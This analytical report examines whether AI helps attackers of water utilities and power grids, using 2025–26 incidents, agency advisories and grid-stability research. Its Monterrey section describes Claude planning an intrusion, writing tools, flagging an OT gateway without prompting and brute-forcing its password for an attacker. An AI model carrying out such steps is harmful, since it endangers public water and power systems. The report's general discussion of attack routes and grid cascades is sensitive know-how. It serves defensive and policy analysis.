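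He distinguishes efficiency, which means doing more with less, from effectiveness, which means reliably achieving what the attacker wants. AI clearly improves attackers' efficiency, in his view, but there is little evidence that it makes capable attackers more effective. Three cases support this:

- In June 2025 an AI system, Xbow, led the ranking of hackers on the bug-reporting site HackerOne. It had submitted almost 1,000 flaws, but many were fairly basic.
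- Later that year Chinese state hackers used Claude against about 30 targets. AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and only a small number of the attacks succeeded.
- A small group used Claude and ChatGPT to steal 150 gigabytes of data from the Mexican government, which took more than 1,000 prompts. A month earlier, human hackers had stolen over 15 times as much from the same government.

The second and third cases are weaker than they look because neither has a baseline. Human hackers might also have failed against most of those 30 targets. Another group stole more from Mexico by hand, but that doesn't show what this group could have done without AI. Maschmeyer accepts that AI greatly helps attackers with few resources, which matters more to the question of small teams than the rest of his theory.

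Evidence since April has weakened Maschmeyer's claim about exploits. Researchers' AI tools produced working PaperCut exploits in a day, and GPT-6.2 Astra formed its own hypotheses and built its own tools on Zero Energy. Maschmeyer attributes AI's limits to the nature of language models and says they are unlikely to disappear, but some of them shrank within months.

His claim about deception has held up better. Markovic reports that Google found the agent systems attackers now use "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch. In a small test, Irregular also found almost no improvement in avoiding detection between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Google expects stealth to improve as the models do.

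One criminal case supports both sides. In May, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described the first zero-day exploit that the company believes an attacker developed with AI. If Google is right, AI can produce an exploit for a flaw nobody has published. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the criminals wanted to use it in a mass attack on a popular administration tool, but their own mistakes probably interfered. Google told the tool's developer about the flaw, and the developer issued a patch.

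The NCSC, like Maschmeyer, expects defenders to keep a structural advantage. They own the systems, can monitor and change them, and decide what counts as normal behaviour. But the agency warns that this advantage takes investment, and Maschmeyer's prediction depends on patching becoming faster. Even noisy attackers are easy to catch only when someone is monitoring the system. Maschmeyer expects AI-assisted attacks to do the most harm to smaller organisations that can't afford good defences, so Ostley would still be in trouble even if he is right about states.

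### Operators who cannot use the gains

Ostley's treatment works runs day and night, so its engineers can't restart a controller whenever a patch comes out. NIST's guide to OT security gives a typical lifetime of 10 to 15 years for OT components, compared with three to five for IT, and explains that operators often have to plan outages days or weeks ahead. Manufacturers no longer issue patches for some old equipment.

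If Ostley patches its controllers once a year, during a planned shutdown, a flaw that becomes public on a random day stays unpatched for six months on average. If attackers take one day instead of 30 to develop an exploit, the average time at risk rises only from 154 days to 182. These machines were safer because attackers had trouble reaching them, needed rare knowledge to use them, or had other priorities, not because exploits took a long time to develop.

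AI especially threatens the last of these protections. Meserole says that small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government may not have been worth a skilled attacker's effort, and that automation will probably change this. A small team has much more reason to attack a utility serving 60,000 people when an agent costs a few hundred dollars per attempt than it did when the work took weeks of an expert's time.

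Ostley has other defences, such as keeping controllers off the internet, separating them from the office network and watching for unusual commands. These work even against flaws that nobody can patch, but someone has to set them up and respond to alarms, including at night. The NCSC has warned that some old technologies may no longer be viable if their owners can't secure them, according to The Record. A large bank could act on that warning fairly quickly, but a small utility might need years to raise the money.

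Several 2026 programmes could help, mostly indirectly. Glasswing improves products that Ostley may use, but Ostley still has to install the patches. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber offers more capable tools to approved security workers, but Ostley doesn't employ any. Industry groups have formed coalitions to secure open-source software, which *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) describes as the technology industry's most exposed systems. After serious flaws were found in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of websites, *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (OpenSSF, 2026) argued that fixes were only a beginning and that shared software needs sustained investment.

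The British government has gone further towards doing the work itself. Its Project DROMOS began as a four-week trial of AI that looks for weaknesses in government networks. After officials extended it to live systems, it found hundreds of potential security issues, some critical. The NCSC is now planning a £70 million centre to look for vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure and the wider economy. It also has £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a network of AI agents that will detect and block attacks inside organisations across the country. Of these, Cyber Shield is closest to what Ostley needs, because an agent can watch the network on a Saturday, when nobody is at work.

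Of the three British projects, only DROMOS has reported results. They count possible flaws in government systems but don't show how many were repaired or how many attacks were prevented. The centre and Cyber Shield are too new to have had a measurable effect. A useful test would be to compare how quickly small utilities install urgent patches and notice an intruder before and after joining.

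## Attacks on water systems and industrial controllers

An agent that has taken over Ostley's office network by Saturday lunchtime can read email and lock the billing files, but it doesn't yet control the pumps. Other computers run the treatment works, and at a well-run utility it takes a separate effort to reach them. In January 2026 an intruder in Mexico tried to get from a utility's office network to its control computers with AI's help and failed. That summer, attackers in the US bypassed office networks by finding controllers that utilities had connected directly to the internet.

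### From the office network to the pumps

Suppose Ostley keeps its controllers on their own network, behind a firewall that lets only a little traffic through, such as tank levels for the weekly report. An intruder on the office network then needs a machine that can reach both networks, such as an engineer's laptop or a gateway, a server that collects data from the plant and displays it to office staff.

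The equipment behind the firewall is unfamiliar to most hackers. Office computers are much the same everywhere, so skills learned at one company work at the next. But Ostley's controllers come from three manufacturers and span 15 years, and each make needs its own programming software. Some accept commands from anyone who can reach them, which is why the firewall is so important.

An intruder can also reach a controller without knowing what it does. Its memory may hold the number 42 with no label, and that number could be a tank level, a pump speed or the point at which an alarm sounds. Changing numbers at random might well stop something, but producing a particular physical result requires the process knowledge that Assante and Lee described.

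Plants also have protections that don't depend on the controller. A float switch can cut the power to a pump when a tank is full, a relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, and a chemist tests water samples by hand. If the controllers fail completely, staff can turn them off and run the pumps manually.

Stored water gives the staff time to do this. If Ostley's 60,000 customers each use 150 litres a day, the town needs 375 cubic metres an hour, so tanks holding 6,000 cubic metres would last 16 hours. If engineers took three hours to get the pumps running by hand, the taps would not run dry. The margin would be smaller if the tanks were half empty or nobody noticed the fault overnight.

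AI helps an attacker with some of these obstacles much more than others. It can explain an unfamiliar controller and suggest what an unlabelled number probably means. Finding a route through the firewall is closer to ordinary hacking, which agents already do well. But AI is little help against a float switch, or against an engineer who drives to the pumping station and switches the pump to manual.

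### The attempt at Monterrey

The water and drainage utility for the Monterrey metropolitan area was one victim of an intruder who had been breaking into Mexican government organisations since December 2025. In late February, Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the intruder's files and asked Dragos, an industrial security company, to help with those about the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 of the files, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written.

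The intruder had Anthropic's Claude plan the intrusion, write the tools and rewrite them when they failed, and used OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data and write up the results in Spanish. Claude's main tool was a 17,000-line program that it named "BACKUPOSINT v9.0 APEX PREDATOR", whose 49 modules used publicly known techniques. A separate program for controlling infected machines went from a basic version to a professional one within two days.

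In January, once inside the utility's office network, the intruder told Claude to gather information about it. The intruder had shown no earlier interest in industrial systems and no meaningful knowledge of them. Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, which let staff monitor and control equipment through a web page. Without any prompting about operational technology, Claude identified the server as an important target and a probable route to the equipment that ran the water system.

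Claude then noticed that the page required only a single password. It studied the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and used a script to try them all. None worked, and Dragos found no further evidence that the intruder had got into the OT.

Dragos concluded that AI had helped the attackers work faster and find their way around the network. Claude identified the gateway within hours of the break-in, while mapping a network by hand usually takes considerably longer, and it cut the time needed to develop tools from days or weeks to hours. It did not give the attackers any new way to attack industrial equipment. Dragos also said it had not seen attackers anywhere use AI to disrupt infrastructure autonomously. The company sells protection against industrial attacks and could gain from a more alarming conclusion, so this one is fairly credible.

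However, that conclusion is about the models of January 2026. By October, the best models in Frenos's test could usually plan an attack on an industrial system. The Monterrey intruder never got far enough to need such a plan, because an ordinary password stopped the attack. A different utility might have left the manufacturer's default password in place.

Dragos based its estimate of the time AI saved on its experience with other intrusions, since nobody watched the same intruder work without AI. But the case is better evidence of uplift than most, because the intruder apparently didn't know what the gateway was, and someone with the same background working without AI could easily have ignored it.

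An invented example shows how much that could matter. Suppose 1,000 intruders a year get into the office networks of utilities, and one in 50 would recognise a gateway and try to enter it. If 1% of gateways have an easily guessed password, those intruders make 20 attempts a year and succeed once every five years. If AI points out the gateway to all 1,000 and half of them try, there are 500 attempts and five successes a year. AI could have this effect without being any better than a person at attacking the gateway or using the systems behind it.

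### The summer attacks on American water systems

NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* reports that one Monday in the summer of 2026, an operator in Braham, Minnesota, found that the pump at the town's treatment plant wasn't working. Crews took the plant offline, and the city asked its about 1,700 residents to save water while they used a backup supply from a local tank. Workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow in a couple of hours.

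Hackers tried to break into at least 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota on 26 and 27 July, according to American University's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems and Why Utilities Are So Vulnerable*. They targeted the controllers in equipment such as pumps and valves rather than the utilities' office computers.

This was possible because many of the controllers were connected to the internet. A pumping station or water tower may be miles from the nearest office, and a cellular modem lets an operator check it without driving there. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) reports that many of the controllers had no firewall or gateway between them and the internet.

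Some utilities may not have known they were exposed. In an alert on 30 July, CISA (2026), the US agency that helps protect infrastructure from cyberattacks, said that contractors and suppliers also install modems, which may not appear in a utility's records or routine security scans. CISA therefore told even utilities with good security to check.

The attackers mostly locked the operators out. The FBI and US Environmental Protection Agency's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) explains that the attackers changed the controllers' passwords and network addresses, so staff could no longer monitor the equipment or, in some cases, control it. Utilities reported flooding and loss of pressure. At least one organisation also found changes to the programs on its controllers at several sites.

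Low pressure is a health risk because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes, and some towns told residents to boil their water. State and local officials said the attacks had not made drinking water unsafe, according to the broadcaster KQ2. The effect on each utility depended on the model of controller, whether it ran equipment or only monitored it, and whether staff could switch to manual operation.

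### How large the campaign was

Estimates of the campaign's size kept growing. On 30 July the FBI knew of affected utilities in at least seven states. Five days later, Axios' *Cyberattacks target water systems in at least 12 states* (2026) raised the count to at least 12. According to Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*, CISA said in late August that it had observed malicious activity against more than 100 exposed water and wastewater systems in July. On 9 December, McLaughlin's *Hacks on water facilities more widespread than previously thought, new research finds* (2026) reported that the hackers had compromised hundreds of American water facilities and hit thousands of industrial devices in more than two dozen countries.

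These figures measure different things. CISA counted exposed systems that attackers had targeted, and a single utility can have several, so SecureWorld's headline, *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*, slightly overstates CISA's finding. A targeted system may also have kept working. The December research covers facilities that attackers compromised, so the increase from "over 100" to "hundreds" is more serious than it looks.

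The campaign still reached only a small part of the sector. The US has more than 150,000 water and wastewater treatment systems, according to NPR, so even 900 compromised facilities would be about 0.6% of them. In August CISA said that no attack had caused significant disruption. That is hard to reconcile with flooding and boil-water notices, unless CISA doesn't count temporary disruption in a small town as significant.

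American officials wondered why the damage wasn't worse. The attacks came during a heat wave, and KQ2 reports that tampering with the devices that monitor chemical dosing could have made the water unsafe. One official asked, "Do we have the C team and they couldn't do worse?" The attackers may have lacked the knowledge to do more, or they may have been holding back. Jake Braun, a former White House cyber official, told NPR that it looked like "a shot across the bow from Iran". Locking people out is also the simplest attack to repeat across hundreds of sites, because the attacker doesn't need to know whether a controller runs a pump or a valve.

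Manual operation kept the harm small, but it depends on having enough people. The FBI and EPA noted that several victims had similar network setups from outside companies, which could let attackers reuse a successful attack on other customers. Suppose one contractor looks after the pumps of 40 towns like Ostley with six engineers, and each engineer needs three hours per town.

| Towns hit at once | Time until the last town has its pumps back | Towns that use up their 16 hours of stored water |
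|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 hours | 0 |
| 12 | 6 hours | 0 |
| 30 | 15 hours | 0 |
| 40 | 21 hours | 10 |

The harm stays limited until the number of towns attacked exceeds what the engineers can handle, and then ten towns lose their water at once. The summer attacks probably stayed well below that point in most places, since Braham recovered within hours. A campaign with ten times as many victims could do much more than ten times the harm if the victims share the same few repair crews.

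### A more dangerous kind of tampering

American agencies had reported more skilled attacks before the lock-outs began. FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes a group that had disrupted controllers in water, energy and local government since at least March. The agencies think the group wanted to cause disruption inside the US and that such attacks had increased, probably because of Iran's hostilities with the US and Israel.

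This group copied the programs that ran its victims' controllers, then altered or deleted parts of them. It also falsified what operators saw on their screens. At one American site, the attackers installed a program that let the equipment keep doing its normal job but overrode the instructions that kept it within safe limits. Some of the changes disabled alarms and emergency shutdowns, so a system could become unsafe without warning.

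That is much closer to the second stage of an attack as Assante and Lee define it, because the attackers had to understand which parts of the program kept the plant safe. The agencies reported operational disruption and financial loss in a few cases, but no deaths or injuries.

Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (30 November 2026) describes a similar change, from defacing operators' screens to manipulating safety controls. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, worked with Siemens and attributed the attacks to CyberAv3ngers, a group that US agencies connect to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The group's earlier campaign, which began in November 2023, compromised at least 75 devices.

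According to IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026), CyberAv3ngers spent 18 months building up and rotating more than 65 rented servers. The group loaded them with the commercial software engineers use to program controllers and needed no custom malware. To someone monitoring the network, its connections could look like an engineer's routine work.

### Who was responsible for the summer attacks

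Iran is the main suspect, but the public evidence of its involvement is stronger for the campaign that began in March than for the July lock-outs. In a memo to utilities at the end of July, American officials mentioned Iran but gave no direct evidence that it had attacked Minnesota (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks*). The security company Forescout noted similar methods and devices in the two sets of attacks but no confirmed link.

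Officials also disagreed in public. President Trump said on 31 July that he didn't "think there was an Iranian cyberattack", Axios reports. By 10 August US intelligence agencies were blaming the Revolutionary Guards for the Minnesota hacks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026).

Unit 42's findings strengthen the case because they tie a named group to a sustained campaign against exposed controllers at American water companies. IntelFusions attributes the July lock-outs to the same group, which is plausible, though they were much cruder than rewriting safety logic. The group could have done both, or someone else could have copied its simpler methods.

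### Whether AI played a part in the water attacks

Nothing published so far shows that AI played a part in the July attacks. CISA, the FBI and the EPA did not mention it in their notices of 30 July. The attacks they described require little skill, because anyone who connects to a controller with no password and no firewall can set a new password on it.

Attackers did similar things before capable AI agents existed. Besides the attacks on the 75 devices in 2023, an attack in north Texas in January 2024 made a water tank overflow. CNN's *US officials find weak security practices at water plants* places it in a series of hacks that used rudimentary techniques and for which Russian-speaking groups claimed responsibility. These cases are a rough baseline for what attackers can do without AI, and the July attacks were of the same type.

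The difference is scale, with the number of devices growing from dozens to thousands if the December research is right. AI might explain some of this growth, because it writes scripts quickly, and a script that finds and attacks one controller can do the same to many. But the growth could also come from 18 months of preparation and a war that gave Iran a reason to act. The victims would find the same locked controllers whether or not the attackers used AI, so AI's role may never become clear.

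### AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers

The most direct official evidence of AI in attacks on controllers is *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, published by NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA on 19 August 2026. It warns that attackers were using scripts written by AI, disguised as ordinary monitoring tools, against Siemens controllers in the US. The agencies called this "not a theoretical risk", but much of what they listed had not yet happened.

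| | Reported by the agencies |
|---|---|
| Observed | Attackers searched for exposed controllers, used AI to write and quickly improve scripts, got in where logins were weak or unchanged, and read and wrote data on controllers |
| Judged likely | They were testing techniques on particular models and preparing to cause disruption later |
| Warned of as possible | Stopped production, damaged equipment, safety incidents, and effects on other businesses that depend on the victim |

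The observed activity is reconnaissance and capability development. The agencies reported no plant shutdowns or injuries. Still, the attackers went further than the intruder at Monterrey, who never got past a login page. Writing data to a working controller can change what the equipment does, even if the attacker intends only a test.

The agencies wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop working scripts. They may well be right, but they did not compare the attackers' work with and without AI, or explain how they knew AI had written the scripts. The scripts used public information about known flaws and freely available software for communicating with the controllers. A competent programmer could probably have written something similar by hand, given more time.

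That fits Dragos's view that AI hasn't supplied new industrial techniques, but it makes the view less reassuring, because old techniques are enough against an internet-connected controller with old flaws. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks said in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) that attackers might once have needed to obtain a device or study its manuals before they could target it successfully. If AI now reads the manuals for them, one of the slower parts of an industrial attack has become faster.

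This warning doesn't show that AI caused the summer's water attacks, although both involved PLCs and Sabin discusses them together. By 30 July the FBI had seen the lock-outs only on controllers made by Rockwell Automation, and a script for Siemens equipment wouldn't work on those. The warning is more closely connected to the Iranian-affiliated group active since March, because that group had also targeted Siemens controllers. But in August the agencies wrote only of "threat actors" and did not name a country.

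### A British power plant and American energy companies

The longest-lasting physical effect at a single site was in Britain. The Telegraph reported that a small power plant was offline for four days in July after a cyberattack, and it blamed hackers linked to Iran (summarised in Stan, 2026, *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days*). The British government said the country's energy system was never at risk, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Iran-linked Cyberattackers Shut Down a UK Power Plant for Four Days* (2026).

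In late August, Mueller told Sabin that the public still didn't know what type of plant the hackers had attacked or which devices they had reached. It is therefore hard to tell whether they stopped the plant themselves or its operators shut it down as a precaution, which makes the attackers' skill hard to judge. Mueller had "medium confidence" that the same attackers were behind the British and American incidents.

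Unit 42 later found that CyberAv3ngers had targeted water and energy organisations in both countries. This makes the Telegraph's account more believable, but evidence that the group targeted British energy companies in general does not show that it shut down this plant. None of the published accounts gives evidence that AI was involved.

Attackers have repeatedly targeted American energy companies. These companies were among the victims of the group that US agencies reported in April, and in August the agencies listed energy among the sectors that the AI-written scripts targeted most. Unit 42's November findings include them too. The agencies in April and Unit 42 in November linked the attacks to Iran, but the agencies did not attribute the August attacks to anyone. Neither these attacks nor the British one caused a blackout, which would take much more than access to one company's controllers.

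### How much this shows about small teams

Almost all of the attackers who reached a controller in 2026 are suspected of working for a state, so their success is poor evidence that a small team could do the same. The attacker in these cases most likely to have been a small team is the Monterrey intruder, who remains unidentified and never reached a controller.

But a state's involvement doesn't prove that the attack needed a state. CyberAv3ngers used rented servers and software that anyone can buy. If each of the 65 servers cost $20 a month, 18 months would cost about $23,000, which a small group could afford. The larger expense was probably the staff who learned how the controllers worked and spent months connecting to them by hand. AI could do some of that work, and it would save a beginner more effort than it would save people who, as Sabin reports, have long studied American infrastructure.

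How much effort AI saves depends on the attack. Locking operators out of an unprotected controller was already easy, so AI can do little more than make such attacks faster and more numerous. Altering a controller's program so that the plant seems normal while its alarms are off requires knowledge of the plant's process, and AI could help much more with that. There is little evidence that it has. Frenos's models produced plans for such attacks in a test, and the Siemens attackers were reading data that would help with such an attack, but no public case shows AI designing a change to a real plant's safety logic.

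Anyone has been able to reach exposed controllers for years, and the people known to have attacked them in large numbers mostly had political motives. A lone hacker makes no money by flooding a pumping station in Minnesota. If few people attacked when it took little skill, lack of skill can't have been the main thing stopping the others, and AI will change their behaviour less than the argument about small teams implies. However, an AI agent that notices industrial equipment on its own, as Claude did, could lead people to targets they had never thought about.

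The controllers in these cases had no firewall, which made them about the weakest targets in the sector. The attacks are therefore also poor evidence of how a small team would do against a utility like Ostley, which has its controllers behind a firewall, though they do show that weak targets are common. Forescout considers exposed controllers, old software and insecure remote access a serious problem, whoever was behind the summer's attacks.

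Disconnecting a controller from the internet, or putting a secure gateway in front of it, blocks the route that the July attackers used, whether or not the attacker uses AI, and costs far less than replacing the controller. Under President Biden, the EPA tried to require basic cybersecurity at water utilities, but it withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court, Sabin reports. For now, most of the work falls to the utilities, many of which didn't know about their modems until the pumps stopped.

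## Power grids: what it takes to cause a large blackout

The attacks on water controllers in 2026 did their damage one site at a time, so locking Braham's staff out of their pump did not affect the pump in the next town. An attack on a power grid could do wider damage, because one failure can cause others hundreds of kilometres away within seconds. But grids lose large pieces of equipment by accident fairly often, so engineers have designed grids to survive such losses.

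### How a grid stays up

Grids store very little electricity, so generators have to produce almost exactly what customers are using at each moment. The grid's frequency shows whether supply matches demand. European generators turn in step, producing a current that alternates 50 times a second (50 Hz). If customers use more than the generators supply, the difference comes out of the energy of the spinning machines, which slow down, and the frequency falls everywhere on the grid.

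When a power station suddenly disconnects, the frequency starts to fall at a rate of

f × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

Here f is the normal frequency, ΔP is the power lost, and S is the total capacity of the generators that are running. H is the grid's inertia, measured as the number of seconds the energy stored in the spinning machines could replace their full output. On a 50 Hz grid with H = 4 seconds, losing 5% of supply makes the frequency fall at 50 × 0.05 / (2 × 4), or about 0.31 Hz per second. If nothing responded, the frequency would reach 49 Hz in just over three seconds.

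Those few seconds give the controls of other power plants time to detect the failure and respond, according to NREL's *Inertia and the Power Grid*, a guide from a US government laboratory. Reserves that operators have kept ready then automatically raise their output and stop the fall in frequency. After that, operators bring in other plants to free the reserves for the next failure.

Operators keep enough reserve to survive the loss of any single large element, such as a power station or a major line. In the Nordic countries, the largest loss they plan for is a Swedish nuclear reactor producing 1,450 MW. According to Nordic Analysis Group's *Requirements for Minimum Inertia in the Nordic Power System* (2025), the frequency must stay at or above 49.0 Hz if that reactor disconnects. The calculated initial fall is about 0.19 Hz per second with the average inertia of 2024, and about 0.36 on a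 day with very low inertia. Because low inertia makes the frequency fall faster, the operators forecast inertia a week ahead and buy extra fast reserves when needed. Operators of the much larger continental European grid plan for a sudden loss of 3,000 MW, according to ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators.

If a loss is too big for the reserves, automatic load shedding begins. Relays disconnect blocks of customers as the frequency drops, starting at 48.8 Hz in the Nordic grid. If the grid loses 5% of its supply and the reserves can replace 3%, cutting off 2% of demand restores the balance and keeps the power on for everyone else.

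An overload can start a cascade. Suppose two parallel lines each carry 60% of their capacity. If one fails, the other has to carry 120%, and its protection disconnects it before it overheats. Generators also disconnect themselves when the frequency or voltage leaves a safe range. Each disconnection protects equipment from damage but puts more strain on the rest of the grid, which can trigger more disconnections.

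### The Iberian blackout

In the blackout of 28 April 2025, Spain lost 25,638 MW of electricity demand and Portugal lost all of its demand, 5,900 MW, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes the sequence of events.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
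| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and the peninsula drops out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The first three losses totalled 2,010 MW, well below the 3,000 MW that continental Europe plans for. The grid collapsed anyway because the voltage was too high. Generators help hold voltage down, so voltage rose when some disconnected, and the higher voltage disconnected more. Spain also allowed higher voltages on its main lines than Portugal did, which left little margin before equipment disconnected automatically. Staff had to switch on some voltage-lowering equipment by hand. About 58% of that equipment's capacity was in use at 12:32, and staff had no time to connect the rest.

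Load shedding started, but disconnecting customers corrects a shortage of power, not excess voltage. It can even raise the voltage, because lightly loaded lines push it up. ENTSO-E's panel found many causes rather than a single root cause, and none of those it listed was an attack. It called the blackout the first of its kind in Europe.

The blackout is evidence that a grid can collapse after losing less generation than it is designed to withstand. An attacker who disconnected the same 2,000 MW at the same moment might have caused the same collapse, but would have needed to know that voltage control was failing in south-west Spain at that time. The operators didn't recognise the danger soon enough to stop it. On most days, a loss of that size would probably not have caused a blackout.

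Most power stations need electricity to start, so engineers have to restore a grid in pieces, starting from the few plants that can start alone and from any neighbouring grid that still has power. Spain had help from France and Morocco, and the IEA's *Electricity 2026* (2026) says full restoration took 12 to 16 hours. Ostley Water's tanks hold 16 hours of supply, so without backup generators it would have run out of water at about the time power returned. A longer blackout would disrupt more services. *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026) describes a 2018 federal study which warned that a hospital could get its power back first and still be unable to function without water and sewerage.

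Accidents also indicate what a national blackout costs. In February 2025 a fault in a protection system disconnected Chile's main north–south line, and about 98% of the population lost power. The system was back to normal by about nine the next morning. The IEA puts the economic loss at roughly $450 million, or about $25 per person affected.

### Attacks on the Ukrainian grid

Hackers first caused a confirmed blackout on 23 December 2015, when they cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. Lee, Assante and Conway reconstructed the attack in *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). The attackers had probably spent at least six months inside the companies' networks, stealing passwords and learning how the control systems worked. They opened switches remotely at all three companies within about half an hour, damaged computers the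 staff needed, and flooded a call centre with calls. Engineers drove to the substations and restored power by hand in one to six hours.

A year later the same group took out one transmission substation near Kyiv, cutting about a fifth of the city's nighttime power consumption for about an hour. This time custom malware operated the switches automatically, long before AI agents could have done so. Joe Slowik, an analyst at Dragos, argued in *CRASHOVERRIDE* (2019) that the attackers had also tried to disable protective equipment, so that engineers would damage the substation when they restored the power. Mistakes in the malware prevented this damage.

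In April 2022 Ukrainian officials and the security company ESET stopped a newer version of the malware before it cut anyone's power. The officials said two million people could have lost electricity. The group caused an outage that October, during a wave of Russian missile strikes. The security company Mandiant, which reported the outage a year later, thought the attackers might have developed the industrial part of the attack in as little as two months. Preparation times were therefore getting shorter before AI was of much use.

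In 2020 the US charged six Russian military intelligence officers over the first two attacks and several others, including NotPetya. Six people is a small team, but these six had salaries, years to practise, access to state intelligence and little fear of arrest.

### The attack on Poland

On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, attackers hit at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, two plants that produce both heat and electricity, and a manufacturer. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, describes the attack as purely destructive. The farms' controllers lost contact with the grid operator, but the farms kept generating. The attackers had enough access that they might have been able to shut the farms down. CERT Polska found that losing all 30 farms would not have made the Polish grid unstable.

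The larger plant supplies heat to almost half a million customers. Someone had been stealing passwords and studying its industrial systems since the spring, though CERT Polska could not confirm that it was the same attacker. Security software stopped the data-destroying malware after it had started running on more than 100 machines.

The attackers did more at the smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. They got in from one of the hacked wind farms, through a private mobile network that both sites used to communicate with the grid operator. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that the attackers explored the plant's network for a week, then shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system. The staff at first blamed a contractor, and reloaded the controllers from backups while the attackers were still in the network.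 No customer lost heat or electricity.

| Attack | Preparation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Six months or more | About 225,000 customers without power for 1–6 hours |
| Kyiv, December 2016 | Months, with purpose-built malware | A fifth of the city's demand lost for about an hour |
| Ukraine, April 2022 | At least several weeks | Stopped before any outage |
| Ukraine, October 2022 | Up to three months in the control system | An outage of undisclosed size |
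| Poland, December 2025 | A week at the smaller plant, possibly nine months at the larger | A turbine stopped, but no customers cut off |

CERT Polska links the Polish attack to a group that analysts associate with Russia's security service, the FSB. ESET and Dragos attributed the attack to a different group with moderate confidence, according to The Hacker News (2026). Whichever group was responsible, the attack required a capable organisation. Even the four-day shutdown of a British plant in 2026 did not cause a wider blackout.

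AI probably wrote one part of the malware that the attackers used against the manufacturer. CERT Polska noticed an odd style and nonsensical comments in a function for overwriting files. The function seemed designed to save time by skipping part of each file, but it ran considerably slower than overwriting the whole file. This one clumsy piece of code is weak evidence of what a better model could have done.

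The hackers' results look modest next to physical attacks on grids. In December 2022 someone shot at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, and about 45,000 customers lost power, some of them for four days. The shooting affected far fewer customers than the 2015 hack in Ukraine, but the outage lasted much longer. A small team that only wants to black out a county therefore has an easier method than hacking. AI would matter more if it let the team attack many places at once from a distance, without the risk of being seen.

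### How bad a blackout could be

The best-known estimate of a much worse attack is *Business Blackout* (2015), by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies. In its scenario, attackers spend months researching the US electricity system and spread malware through the control rooms of power stations in the north-east. The malware finds 50 generators that it can control and makes them burn out. The blackout covers fifteen states and Washington, DC, and leaves 93 million people without power. Some areas get power back within a day, but others wait weeks.

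The cost to the US economy is $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version, where 100 generators are damaged. The milder version costs about $2,600 per person, roughly a hundred times the figure for Chile. Higher American incomes explain some of the gap, but much of it comes from the length of the blackout, which results from Lloyd's assumption that the generators would break. The scenario was a stress test for insurers and is not evidence that anyone, let alone a small team, could carry out such an attack.

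### Attacking demand instead of supply

An attacker might be able to cause a large blackout without breaking into a power company, by taking over internet-connected household devices that use a lot of power, such as air conditioners and water heaters, and switching them on together. *BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) studied this kind of attack. In a model of the Polish grid at its summer peak in 2008, a 1% rise in demand overloaded one line after another until 86% of demand was no longer being met. The attacker would have needed about 210,000 air conditioners, the equivalent of 1.5% of Polish households.

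That result is alarming because criminals have taken over much larger numbers of cameras and routers. But *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019) found much less severe effects. It modelled a North American grid with more than 5,000 connection points and examined more closely how the grid's protective equipment would react. The attacks could split the grid into separate parts or trigger load shedding, so some customers would still lose power, but the protections prevented a complete blackout in a large variety of cases.

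Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah (2022) revisited the question in *MaDIoT 2.0*. Cardenas had also worked on the earlier study. The new study gave the attacker better information about the grid, so that the devices could switch on where and when it was least stable. These attacks were more dangerous than switching on devices at random across the grid. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much the attacker knows, and AI could plausibly help someone use public data to work out when and where a grid is least stable.

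The Iberian blackout is another reason to be cautious about the reassuring result, because many generators in Spain had protection settings that differed from the official requirements or from what the grid needed. A model that assumes every protection works as designed would miss this. But the cascade in the 2008 Polish model depended on one unusually stressed moment, so it isn't a good guide to an ordinary day.

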